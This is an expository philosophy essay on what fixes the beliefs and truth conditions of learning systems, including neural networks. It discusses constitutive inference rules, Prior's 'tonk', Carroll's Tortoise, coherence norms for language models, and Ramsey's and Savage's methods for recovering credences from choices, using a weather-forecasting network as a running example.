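# What fixes a learning system's beliefs and their truth conditions: fixed rules of reasoning or ongoing practice

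## Beliefs, truth conditions and the question of what fixes them

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, such as that a mug is on the desk or that this is the twenty-first century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that believing something does not require reflection or imply doubt, and that most beliefs are mundane. Philosophers have mostly asked about the beliefs of humans and other animals, but neural networks raise similar questions, because a trained network also has internal states that past experience has shaped and that guide what it does next. Anything with such states, living or artificial, is a learning system. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes one of its states a belief, and what makes that belief true in some circumstances and false in others.

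### Belief, content and credence

Most philosophers treat belief as an attitude to a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The proposition is the belief's content, the way it represents the world as being. Different attitudes can have the same content, as when one person fears that it will rain, another hopes so and a third believes it. A content has a truth condition, meaning the circumstances in which a belief with that content is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is as the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. If it stays sunny, someone who believed that it would rain was mistaken, but someone who only wanted rain was not.

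Some philosophers go further and identify a belief's content with its truth condition. Robert Stalnaker takes the content to be the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which the belief is true. This view has difficulty with mathematics. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, so they would have the same content, yet a child can believe the first without ever having heard of a cosine. The difference between content and truth condition hardly matters for beliefs about tomorrow's weather.

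Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief, usually a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bets are the standard way to connect this number with behaviour. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. For someone with credence *c* that the restaurant is open, the ticket's expected value is *c* × $1 + (1 − *c*) × $0, or *c* dollars. A person who thinks "open" is three times as likely as "closed" has a credence of 0.75 and so should pay at most 75 cents. Someone can still have a high credence in a proposition without believing it. For example, the holder of one ticket in a large lottery may have credence 0.9999 that it will lose and yet regard the matter as unsettled.

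Theorists define credence either by the price a person *would* pay for a bet or by the price they *should* pay. The first definition relies on a regularity, a fact about what tends to happen, and the second on a norm, a standard of correctness. Accounts of belief divide in the same way. Many functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, hold that believing P and believing that P implies Q typically causes a belief that Q. Nick Zangwill holds that a person with those two beliefs *ought* to believe Q, whether or not they do. Others base the norm on truth, and hold that to think of an attitude as a belief is, in part, to think of it as correct only if it is true.

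On most views, a belief differs from a hope or a supposition with the same content in the role it plays. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* sorts the conditions for this role into inputs (seeing rain typically causes the belief that it is raining), outputs (the belief leads to behaviour that would serve the person's desires if the content were true) and relations to other mental states. People who expect rain will take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and also believe that umbrellas keep water off, so no single piece of behaviour reveals a belief by itself.

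### What training does, and what it leaves open

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples. A loss function measures how badly the output does on some task, and an optimization algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the loss. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Its developers then train it further on sample conversations and on feedback from people who rank its answers, which favours replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Nobody specifies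 at any stage what a given internal state should stand for.

Whether such states count as beliefs is disputed. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a looser category, "generalized propositional attitudes", which would cover even a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. He also applies to neural networks an older distinction between attitudes active at a given moment and standing ones, such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France. The active attitudes would lie in the network's current activity and the standing ones in its weights. The looser category postpones the argument about whether such systems have minds, but it does not settle which content a state has.

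That requires a content-fixing theory, a theory of which facts give a state its content. Philosophers call it a metasemantic theory, or a psychosemantic theory when the states are mental. It differs from a list of states' contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies a community's table manners. The anthropologist could record which acts at table count as rude, or explain what it is about these people that makes this code of manners, rather than another, apply to them. Similarly, reporting that a neuron represents edges differs from explaining that it does so because of its causal connections to edges.

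### Three questions about foundations

The word "foundation" appears in answers to three different questions: what justifies a belief, what makes a step of reasoning correct, and what makes a state a belief with a content.

Foundationalism about justification is the view that some beliefs are justified without depending on any others, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. The classical argument for it is a regress argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces with an example. Someone believes that Fred will die soon, on the grounds that Fred has an untreatable cancer. If the belief about the cancer is only a hunch, the belief about Fred's death is unjustified too, because an unjustified premise cannot justify a conclusion. The premise therefore needs a justified premise behind it, and that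 one needs another. Unless nobody is justified in believing anything, there are three possible responses. Foundationalists hold that the chain stops at foundations. Coherentists hold that justification does not run in a chain, and that beliefs can be justified by belonging to a system whose members support one another. Infinitists hold that the chain can go on forever without harm. The University of Southampton's *Justification* names Catherine Elgin as a defender of coherentism and Peter Klein as a defender of infinitism.

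A belief can also fail because of the step that led to it. Suppose the evidence for Fred's early death is a short "lifeline" on his palm. Anyone can check the palm, but there is no reason to think that palm lines have to do with length of life. Logic may not settle which steps are correct, since Gilbert Harman argued that what follows logically does not straightforwardly determine how one ought to reason. *Three ways in which logic might be normative* (Steinberger, 2018) takes up this challenge. Suppose someone believes that a falling barometer always brings rain, sees it fall, and then sits through a cloudless day. Logic shows that these beliefs cannot all be true, but not which one to drop. A foundationalist about reasoning adds fixed rules for such cases, such as the axioms of probability together with Bayes' rule, the usual formula for revising credences on new evidence.

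The question of content comes before either of these. The hunch about the cancer has no justification, but it is still a belief that Fred has cancer, and whether it is true depends on the state of Fred's body. Every link in the regress of justification presupposes content of this sort. A philosopher can therefore be a coherentist about justification while holding that fixed rules determine content, or the reverse. Content and correct reasoning are more closely connected, since on some views a thinker must at least roughly follow certain rules, called constitutive rules, to have a given belief at all. In *Normativity* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski seeks a theory of reasoning that leaves every rule open to revision, and he likewise sets the regress of justification aside as not the main point of disagreement.

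### A number that rises before rain

Suppose a weather station trains a small network on ten years of its own records. Each morning the network receives readings from a barometer and a humidity sensor and produces a number *p* between 0 and 1. Each evening a record-keeper writes "rain" or "dry" in the log. The loss is −log *p* if the entry is "rain" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "dry", so an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the entry is "rain" and about 2.30 if it is "dry". A number inside the network, R, feeds into *p* and rises before rain. When R passes a threshold, the station sends out an umbrella warning.

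R could mean "it will rain". It could mean "the pressure is falling", or "the record-keeper will write 'rain'". In the ten years of records the three went together on almost every day, so the records give little help. They come apart on unusual mornings, and then it matters a good deal which content R has:

| A morning on which R is high | "It will rain" | "The pressure is falling" | "The record-keeper will write 'rain'" |
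|---|---|---|---|
| The barometer drops, but the day stays dry and the log is accurate | false | true | false |
| The barometer drops and rain falls, but the record-keeper sleeps through it and writes "dry" | true | true | false |
| A faulty humidity sensor pushes R up; the barometer is steady, and a garden sprinkler fills the rain gauge | false | false | true |

Chalmers finds two kinds of principle in most theories of what fixes content. Information principles tie a state's content to what the state correlates with under the relevant conditions, and use principles tie it to the processing and behaviour that the state drives. R may well correlate most closely with pressure, since the barometer feeds it directly, but its use points to rain, because umbrellas are useful against rain. If content depends instead on the task on which training improved the network, the log entry is also a candidate,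 since the loss depends on nothing else about the day. Even the argument from use assumes that the warnings are meant to keep people dry, just as a person's umbrella is evidence of a belief about rain only if we assume that the person dislikes getting wet.

Jerry Fodor raised two problems for causal theories of the mind in the 1980s, and Landau and Keren (2026) apply them to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. The first is that a dog causes brain activity through the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and it is unclear why the activity should represent the dog and not one of these. The second, which Fodor called the disjunction problem, is about error. If a horse in bad light sets off the same activity, a simple causal theory has no ground for calling this a mistake, because the activity might just as well mean "dog or horse in bad light". Landau and Keren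 also warn, citing a proof by Gröger and colleagues, that the larger a network is, the more accidental correlations there can be between its activity and any property of interest.

On the disjunctive answer, R means "whatever makes R rise". R would then be true on all three mornings in the table and could never be false, which is a reason to reject the answer. Correlation without any possibility of error is common in nature. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without representing it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) sets three conditions for a state to represent something: it carries the information, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent. Chalmers treats the last condition as a test that a theory of what fixes content must pass,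 not as something that helps fix content. That seems right, because knowing that R can be false does not tell us when it is false. But the possibility of error does help explain what a system does. The natural explanation of the needless warning on the dry morning in the table's top row is that R wrongly indicated rain. If R means that the pressure is falling, R was correct, and the fault must lie in the link from R to the warning.

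Real weather models raise the same difficulty. GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) broke the network's internal activity down into simpler components, called features, and found one that follows tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins. The feature scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human-labelled storms, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. They noted that the feature might only be responding to strong rotation of the air, which would make it a superficial hurricane detector. So they turned it up and down inside the network, and the predicted storms grew stronger and weaker in physically consistent ways. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses the feature, but weaker evidence about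 whether the feature represents cyclones or only rotation, because more rotation also strengthens a storm.

It can also be ambiguous what time a feature represents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, compared GraphCast's features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In the middle layer that they studied most closely, the feature that best matched the storms' position also followed the pattern of low pressure around them, with a median correlation of 0.64. In the deeper layers, the leading features matched a storm's position and pressure six hours later better than its current position and pressure. "There is a cyclone here" and "there will be a cyclone here in six hours" have different truth conditions, and the comparison cannot establish which of these contents a feature has. Liu and colleagues claim only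 that the features correspond to cyclone attributes, not that the model uses them.

More measurements of R would not settle the matter either, until someone specifies which measurements bear on content and why. One way to specify this is to fix in advance how beliefs should be used. For example, a belief that it will rain must grow stronger with evidence of rain, the credences in "rain" and "no rain" must add up to 1, and someone who believes it will rain and wants to stay dry must take an umbrella. The interpreter then assigns the network's beliefs the contents on which it comes closest to following these rules. Accounts of content that hold some rules of correct reasoning fixed in this way are foundationalist. Practice-based accounts start from what happens to R over time: what the station does with it, which warnings people complain about, and which errors the next round of training removes.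 They treat every rule as open to revision and hold that this history settles both what the network believes and how it ought to use its beliefs.

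## The view that rules of correct reasoning make a state a belief

People who understand the word "and" will infer "it is raining and it is windy" from the separate beliefs that it is raining and that it is windy, and will infer either half from the combined sentence. Someone who never made any of these inferences, and saw no reason to, would not mean *and* by the word, even if they could recite a dictionary definition. Foundationalists about content hold that having the concept *and* consists in being disposed to make these inferences. On their view, other concepts, and perhaps belief itself, also depend on constitutive rules.

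### How rules produce a truth table

In logic, the introduction rule for "and" lets us infer "A and B" from A and B. Its elimination rules let us infer A, and also B, from "A and B". Suppose that these rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Then if A and B are both true, "A and B" must be true too. If either is false, "A and B" must be false, because otherwise an elimination rule would lead from a true sentence to a false one.

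| A | B | "A and B" | Rule that settles the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | introduction |
| true | false | false | elimination to B |
| false | true | false | elimination to A |
| false | false | false | either elimination |

This account explains how thinkers' dispositions determine the circumstances in which their belief is true, as a theory of what fixes content should.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* (2010), the rules for "and" allow only its usual truth table, but the rules for "or", "if" and "not" allow other readings too. Rudolf Carnap raised this problem in 1943. Suppose there are two situations, one with rain and no snow, the other with snow and no rain, and a sentence counts as "true" only if it holds in both. "It is raining or it is snowing" is then true, although neither half is. Valid arguments still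 never lead from truth to untruth, because whatever follows from sentences that hold in both situations also holds in both. A cruder deviant reading makes every sentence true, including both A and "not A", so no argument can lead to a falsehood.

Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, defend the claim that dispositions to infer fix truth conditions. Their solution depends on requiring a valid rule to hold within each assignment of truth values separately, where "C follows from A" is satisfied as long as A is untrue or C is true. The elimination rule for "or" says that if C follows from "it is raining" and also from "it is snowing", then C follows from "it is raining or it is snowing". On the deviant reading, the "or" sentence is true although neither of its parts is. Any C then follows from each part, so the rule would require every sentence to be true. Since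 "it is raining" is untrue, the deviant reading breaks the rule. To exclude the reading on which every sentence is true, Murzi and Topey treat the sign for absurdity as a punctuation mark, not as a sentence that could itself be true. James Garson proved that, with validity understood in this local way, the classical rules allow only the classical truth tables.

This answers Carnap, but it is hard to see which of a thinker's inferences would show whether they treat the rules as valid in the local sense, because the same arguments come out valid either way.

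### From single concepts to belief as such

Christopher Peacocke built a general theory of concepts on the model of "and". Each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept *and*, a thinker must find the introduction and elimination steps compelling without having worked out from something else that they are correct. Concepts outside logic have other kinds of condition. To have *red*, very roughly, a thinker must be willing to judge that a thing is red when it looks red. A concept refers to whatever would make the judgments in its possession condition true and the inferences truth-preserving.

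Oza (2020), in *Logical Form and the Limits of Thought*, makes the more ambitious claim that nothing counts as thinking unless it shows some sensitivity to logical rules. A person whose every judgment contradicts itself might look out a window and judge that it is raining and not raining, that an umbrella is necessary and unnecessary, and that the rain will soon stop and will not soon stop. These "judgments" do not depend on the evidence, since the person would make them whatever the weather. They do not help make sense of anything the person does, and none of them rationally supports any other. It is hard to see what could give such states a content, so they seem to be empty tokens rather than beliefs.

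Oza compares logic with the law of contract. Someone who ignores the criminal law commits a crime, but someone who ignores the rules for making a contract has not made one. The opposing view, which Oza traces to John MacFarlane's reading of Kant, is that thought need only be assessable by logical standards, however illogical it is. Oza replies that something must explain why judgments can be assessed this way and a cup of coffee cannot. If the explanation rules out endlessly illogical thought, then thinking has to be somewhat logical. If it does not, then the person at the window is thinking. Oza finds this hard to believe but admits to having no decisive argument against it.

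The minimum of logic that Oza requires of a thinker includes non-contradiction and modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q. It cannot require perfect consistency, because people plainly have confused beliefs, but it does rule out obvious and wholesale illogicality.

### "Tonk", and why some rules create no concept

If rules of inference create meanings, it might seem that anyone can create a meaning by writing down some rules. Arthur Prior made this into an objection in 1960 by inventing the connective "tonk". Its introduction rule allows the step from A to "A tonk B", and its elimination rule allows the step from "A tonk B" to B. So:

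1. Snow is white.
2. Snow is white tonk the moon is cheese. (introduction, from 1)
3. The moon is cheese. (elimination, from 2)

Anyone who accepts "tonk" can derive any sentence from any other in two steps. When A is true and B is false, the introduction rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the elimination rule requires it to be false. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an assignment of truth values satisfies both rules only if it makes every sentence true or every sentence false.

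Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in 1962 that a language already has facts about what follows from what before a new word is added. The rules for the new word should therefore be a conservative extension, which permits no new inferences among sentences that do not contain the word. "And" passes this test, since anything that follows by way of "A and B" already followed from A and B as separate premises. "Tonk" fails it, because it permits an inference from "snow is white" to a sentence about cheese, which did not previously follow.

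Belnap also saw, as Romero Rodríguez points out, that the verdict on "tonk" depends on the existing relation of consequence. Ripley (2014), in *Anything goes*, builds on this point. "Tonk" causes trouble only if inferences can be chained, so that what follows from a consequence of A also follows from A. Ripley concludes that any rules can introduce a word, but that they settle its meaning only given a prior notion of validity. Following Greg Restall, Ripley says that premises entail a conclusion when it is out of bounds to assert the premises and deny the conclusion. This is awkward for a foundationalist who wants the rules for individual words to fix meaning on their own, because on Ripley's account the norms that govern conversation settle what is out of bounds.

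In *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian defends constitutive rules and Williamson opposes them. Boghossian has a simpler explanation of why "tonk" expresses no concept. He argues that nobody could follow its rules, because a person would have to be prepared to infer anything from anything, and that would no longer be recognizable as inference or belief. Oza's person at the window fails in much the same way.

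A rule that is merely bad, however, seems able to help create a concept, even though nobody is entitled to reason by it. Michael Dummett's example is the old slur "boche", whose users were prepared to infer "he is a boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is a boche". Peacocke requires the rules of a genuine concept to preserve truth, which would mean that the word expressed no concept. Boghossian finds it hard to believe that people who used such words had no complete thoughts. That seems right, since a prejudice must have a content in order to be false.

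### Carroll's Tortoise and blind inference

What does following a rule consist in? One natural answer is that the thinker believes that the rule is valid and applies this belief to the case in hand. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this cannot be right in general. The Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
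- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles writes this down as C and asks the Tortoise to grant it. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, so the Tortoise has him write that down too, as D. It grants D but sees no need to accept Z until Achilles has added E. Months later, Achilles has passed the thousandth step and is still adding premises.

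Each of the added sentences is true, but accepting them does not help the Tortoise, because it needs to infer Z from what it already accepts, not accept another premise. If every inference required a prior belief that the inference was valid, no one could ever draw a conclusion.

W. V. Quine used a similar argument in "Truth by Convention", from the mid-1930s, against the idea that logical truths are true because people have adopted conventions about words like "if" and "every". There are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions have to be general, for example that every sentence of a certain form counts as true. To derive a particular truth from this convention, someone has to reason that every sentence of that form is true, that this sentence has that form, and that it is therefore true. That reasoning already uses the logic that the convention was supposed to create. Fox (2010),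 in *Quine's Master Argument*, holds that Quine's argument generalizes Prior's point about "tonk" and defeats some of the replies to Prior.

Quine considered the answer that people adopt conventions through their behaviour and only later put them into words. He granted that this was possible, but doubted whether calling such behaviour a convention would explain anything. The same doubt applies to constitutive rules. If a rule only describes what thinkers are disposed to do, it is unclear what makes it a rule. Saul Kripke's sceptic later pressed this question by asking which of many rules a finite set of dispositions fits.

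Boghossian is concerned with justification. He learns from a schedule that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and from a calendar that today is the 20th. He concludes that she is playing. The validity of this inference is not enough to justify the conclusion. If *x*, *y*, *z* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is greater than 2, then *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ cannot equal *z*ⁿ, but someone who simply jumped from the premises to the conclusion, knowing nothing of the proof of Fermat's last theorem, would have no justification. Requiring the thinker to know that the inference is valid leads back to the Tortoise's regress. Even if Boghossian knew that every modus ponens inference is valid, he would need modus ponens to apply this knowledge to the inference about Argerich.

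Boghossian answers that some inferences are "blind but blameless". A thinker makes them without any prior reason to think them valid, but is not at fault, because nobody can have the concepts involved without making them. For example, someone with no disposition to use modus ponens could not have the thought "if today is the 20th, Argerich is playing", so nobody could acquire that thought first and then investigate whether modus ponens was reliable before starting to use it.

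This cannot hold for every concept-creating rule, as "boche" shows, and truth-preserving rules cause trouble too. Boghossian invents the word "flurg", with the rules that any elliptical equation is flurg and that anything flurg can be correlated with a modular form. These rules never lead from truth to falsehood, but only because of a theorem that Andrew Wiles had to prove to get to Fermat's Last Theorem, and coining a word does not entitle anyone to believe that theorem. So Boghossian requires thinkers to use a conditional version of a concept wherever there is one. For instance, someone can have the concept *neutrino* by accepting only that *if* anything fits the theory of neutrinos, neutrinos do, and still ask whether any exist. "If" itself has no conditional version, because stating the condition would require "if", so a thinker may reason with it unconditionally.

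In *Logical Normativity, the Laws of Thought, and Our Form of Life*, Dunn (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from a related puzzle, the adoption problem. A person who did not already reason by modus ponens could not start to do so by accepting a theory that recommends it, because applying the theory would take modus ponens. Dunn thinks the same of universal instantiation, the step from "every F is G" to "this F is G", and argues that nobody can drop either rule. On this view, people can revise their theories of logic but not these two rules, which they use to assess those theories. This is a serious challenge to practice-based accounts, which allow the revision of every rule. However, the puzzle concerns adopting a rule by reasoning, and training can give a network a disposition, or remove one, without the network first accepting a theory.

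### Experts who reject the rule

Timothy Williamson objects that people who understand a word perfectly well may reject the inference that supposedly gives it its meaning. Smokrovic sets out three of his cases, two of which concern the sentence "every vixen is a female fox". One would expect anyone who understands this sentence to accept it. Peter rejects it because he thinks that "every F is G" implies that there are Fs, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are no vixens. Stephen worries about borderline cases, such as the distant ancestors of foxes, and has adopted a theory of vagueness on which the sentence is not quite true. Both talk normally with everyone else, and their neighbours think they have odd opinions but understand English.

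In the third case, which is real, the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens in 1985. Before the American presidential election of 1980, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. Modus ponens gives the conclusion that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, but anyone who had seen the polls thought that Carter would win in that case. Whether or not McGee was right, it would be absurd to say that he did not understand "if".

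Williamson concludes that a speaker can have a concept by understanding a word for it, even if they reject the inferences that having the concept supposedly requires.

Defenders can reply by distinguishing dispositions from opinions. Smokrovic holds that dispositions are constitutive of understanding, and a person can keep a disposition while accepting a theory that overrides it. McGee presumably went on using modus ponens in everyday reasoning. Oza adds that particular inferences can strike a person as compelling even if the person does not recognize the general rule they fall under, so someone can reject the rule and still follow it. This reply handles McGee's case fairly well, but it works less well for an expert who believes the deviant theory so thoroughly, and for so long, that the disposition disappears.

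Oza's own argument for constitutive rules starts from the fact that people can question almost any commitment, however obvious, and still understand it, as the deviant experts do. Peter and Stephen count as questioning "every vixen is a female fox", rather than just making odd noises, because they can tell what supports their view and what conflicts with it. Oza argues that these general abilities consist in following logical rules. This seems the best of the replies, but it makes the account much more modest, because very few rules remain fixed. Most of what gives "vixen" or "every" its particular content must come from something else.

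The justification claim faces stronger objections than the content claim. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch argue that facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental reason why people are justified in using modus ponens. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) acknowledges that a correct understanding of inference threatens to undermine his earlier account. Neither point shows that someone could have the concept *if* without making any inferences with it.

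### Coherence norms and language models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether such rules apply to language models at all. They distinguish irrational systems, which break norms that apply to them, from arational ones such as toasters, to which the norms do not apply. They focus mainly on coherence norms, for example that one ought not to believe both P and not-P.

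Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a model has internal states that represent the world. To be beliefs, these states must also have truth as their standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, which they would not have made by merely imagining it. In a model trained only to predict text, the states function to help with prediction, and a false picture of the world that made prediction easier would serve that function well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs. It also shouldn't be required to be coherent, since the text it has to learn is full of contradictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the same states. The norm of consistency then applies, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

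Applying norms to credences requires a way to measure them. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all answers that amount to "yes", then do the same for "no". The credence in *p* is the "yes" total divided by the sum of both totals. If "yes" answers get 0.6, "no" answers 0.2 and evasions the remaining 0.2, the credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. They measure the credence in "not *p*" with a separate question, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the two credences add up to 1.

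James Joyce argued that credences in a claim and its negation *should* add up to 1. His argument uses the Brier score to measure inaccuracy. The score is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in rain and also 0.7 in no rain. If it rains, its score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.7)² = 0.58, and the score is the same if it doesn't. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in either case, so they are more accurate whether or not it rains. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however things turn out, which gives anything that aims at accuracy a reason to be coherent.

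In this argument the norms apply *because* the states are beliefs, whereas on a strict constitutive account, following the norms is part of what makes the states beliefs. The two views can lead to different conclusions about whether a model has beliefs. Suppose a model is trained on a corpus that happens to be true and consistent, though nobody selected it for that, and the model gives perfectly coherent answers. The constitutive account gives no obvious reason to deny that it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues have a reason to deny it, because the model's states only happen to be accurate and do not have accuracy as their purpose.

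It is difficult to test whether models meet the norms. When a fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it may be reasoning badly, or it may have learned contradictory training text well. Hofweber and colleagues describe experiments with a model trained from scratch on partly artificial text, whose degree of incoherence the researchers could control. The model's probabilities tracked that degree. Hofweber and colleagues take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms are effective in models, but it is weak evidence, because a system that merely learned its text would show the same pattern. Attempts to revise the model's beliefs fell far short of ideal Bayesian updating.

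### What the rules can settle about R

The weather station's R feeds into *p* and can trigger a warning, but it takes part in almost no inferences. The network has no state for "not", "if" or "every". If we read 1 − *p* as its credence in "no rain", the two credences always add up to 1 by arithmetic, whatever R means, so their coherence is no evidence of anything. A foundationalist can reasonably say that R is not a belief. Oza likewise distinguishes thinking from the information-processing of a thermostat. But some other theory must then explain in what sense R was mistaken when the station sent out a needless warning.

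In a larger network, the rules would constrain the contents of states more, but they still would not settle what R means. Suppose the station adds a state W that rises before wind, and a state S that is high exactly when R and W are both high. The network then moves from R and W to S, and S is never high without both of them, so S fits the rules for "and". If R means that it will rain, S means that there will be rain and wind, but if R means that the pressure is falling, S means that the pressure is falling and there will be wind. The rules settle how the content of S depends on the contents of R and W, whatever those contents are. To determine whether R is about rain, pressure or the record-keeper's log, a foundationalist needs further rules that connect beliefs with evidence and action.

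## Reading beliefs off choices by assuming rules of rational choice

The best-known rule that connects belief with action is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much someone wants an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's credence in each. Anyone who follows this rule reveals something about their credences whenever they choose. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to recover people's credences from their choices.

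### Ramsey's measurement of credence

The difficulty is that the price of a bet depends on two things at once. Someone who pays only 40 cents for the ticket on the restaurant may doubt that it is open, or may care little about an extra dollar. Ramsey separated the two by starting with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin's landing heads. Suppose a woman prefers a bicycle to a book. An experimenter offers her two gambles: the bicycle if heads and the book if tails, or the reverse. If she is indifferent between them, then

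P(heads) × u(bicycle) + P(tails) × u(book) = P(heads) × u(book) + P(tails) × u(bicycle),

where P is her credence and u her utility. This simplifies to (P(heads) − P(tails)) × (u(bicycle) − u(book)) = 0. She doesn't value the prizes equally, so P(heads) must equal P(tails). It seems to follow that each is 0.5, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out, this step presupposes that her credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1.

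The experimenter can now use the coin to measure her utilities. If she values a watch exactly as much as a coin toss between the bicycle and the book, the watch's utility is halfway between theirs. Comparing more prizes in this way fills in the scale. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the experimenter can set the book at 0 and the bicycle at 100. To find her credence in rain, the experimenter looks for a prize that she values exactly as much as the gamble "the bicycle if it rains, the book if it doesn't". If that prize has utility 30, her credence in rain is (30 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.3. This works only if rain makes no difference to how much she wants a bicycle.

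This can be mistaken for a proof that people have such credences, or that they ought to. Bradley complains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that decision theorists have rarely distinguished measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about rational beliefs. Ramsey himself gave up his earlier psychological reading of numerical degrees of belief in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility.

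### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that yields both probabilities and utilities. He assumed only that an agent has preferences among acts, whereas other arguments for probability often assume numbers from the start. For instance, *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* notes that Cox's theorem has as an axiom that the plausibility of a statement is a real number.

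In his framework a state is a complete way the relevant part of the world could be, and an event is a set of states. An act assigns a consequence to every state: taking an umbrella leads to "dry but encumbered" whatever the weather, and leaving it leads to "wet" in some states and "dry and unencumbered" in others. The main axioms, in words, are these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
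- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it does so whichever event occurs.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
- It is possible to divide the states into events so improbable that changing an act's consequence on any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

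Write *f* ≿ *g* when the agent likes act *f* at least as much as act *g*. For acts with finitely many consequences, the theorem states that if the preferences obey the axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function *u* such that

*f* ≿ *g* if and only if Σ P(E) *u*(*f*ᴇ) ≥ Σ P(E) *u*(*g*ᴇ),

where each sum runs over events E on which the act has a single consequence, *f*ᴇ or *g*ᴇ. According to *Context-dependent Utilities*, P is unique and *u* is unique up to a linear transformation, so *u* can only be replaced by *au* + *b* with *a* positive.

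The probabilities come from comparing bets. Suppose that, for the same prize, an agent would rather bet on rain than on 299 tickets in a fair thousand-ticket lottery, but would rather bet on 301 tickets than on rain. Its P(rain) then lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and larger lotteries narrow the gap. The last axiom guarantees events fine enough for such comparisons.

The theorem gives a theory of content less than it seems to, because it relies on two inputs besides the agent's preferences. The first is the theorist's description of the states and consequences. The theorem can assign a degree of belief to rain only if the theorist has already listed rain as an event. Because events are sets of states, every mathematical truth must also get probability 1. Logical induction, a more recent theory of reasoning, drops this requirement. The second input is the rule that the agent maximizes expected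 utility. P is the only probability function that yields these preferences under that rule, but other credences yield the same preferences under other rules.

### A ticket that fits three descriptions

A constructed example makes the dependence on the rule plain. An agent will give up at most 2.5 for a ticket that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and it will give up the same for a ticket on tails. (The 2.5 comes out of money that the agent would otherwise receive, so it never ends up with less than nothing.) At least three descriptions fit these choices:

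- It has credence 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails, and multiplies the prize by the credence: 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. These credences are incoherent, since they add up to only 0.5.
- It has credence 0.5 in each side, but it is cautious and gives a chance *p* the weight *p*²: 0.5² × 10 = 2.5.
- It has credence 0.5 in each side and weights chances normally, but its utility for a sum of money is the square root of the sum. The ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, which is also √2.5.

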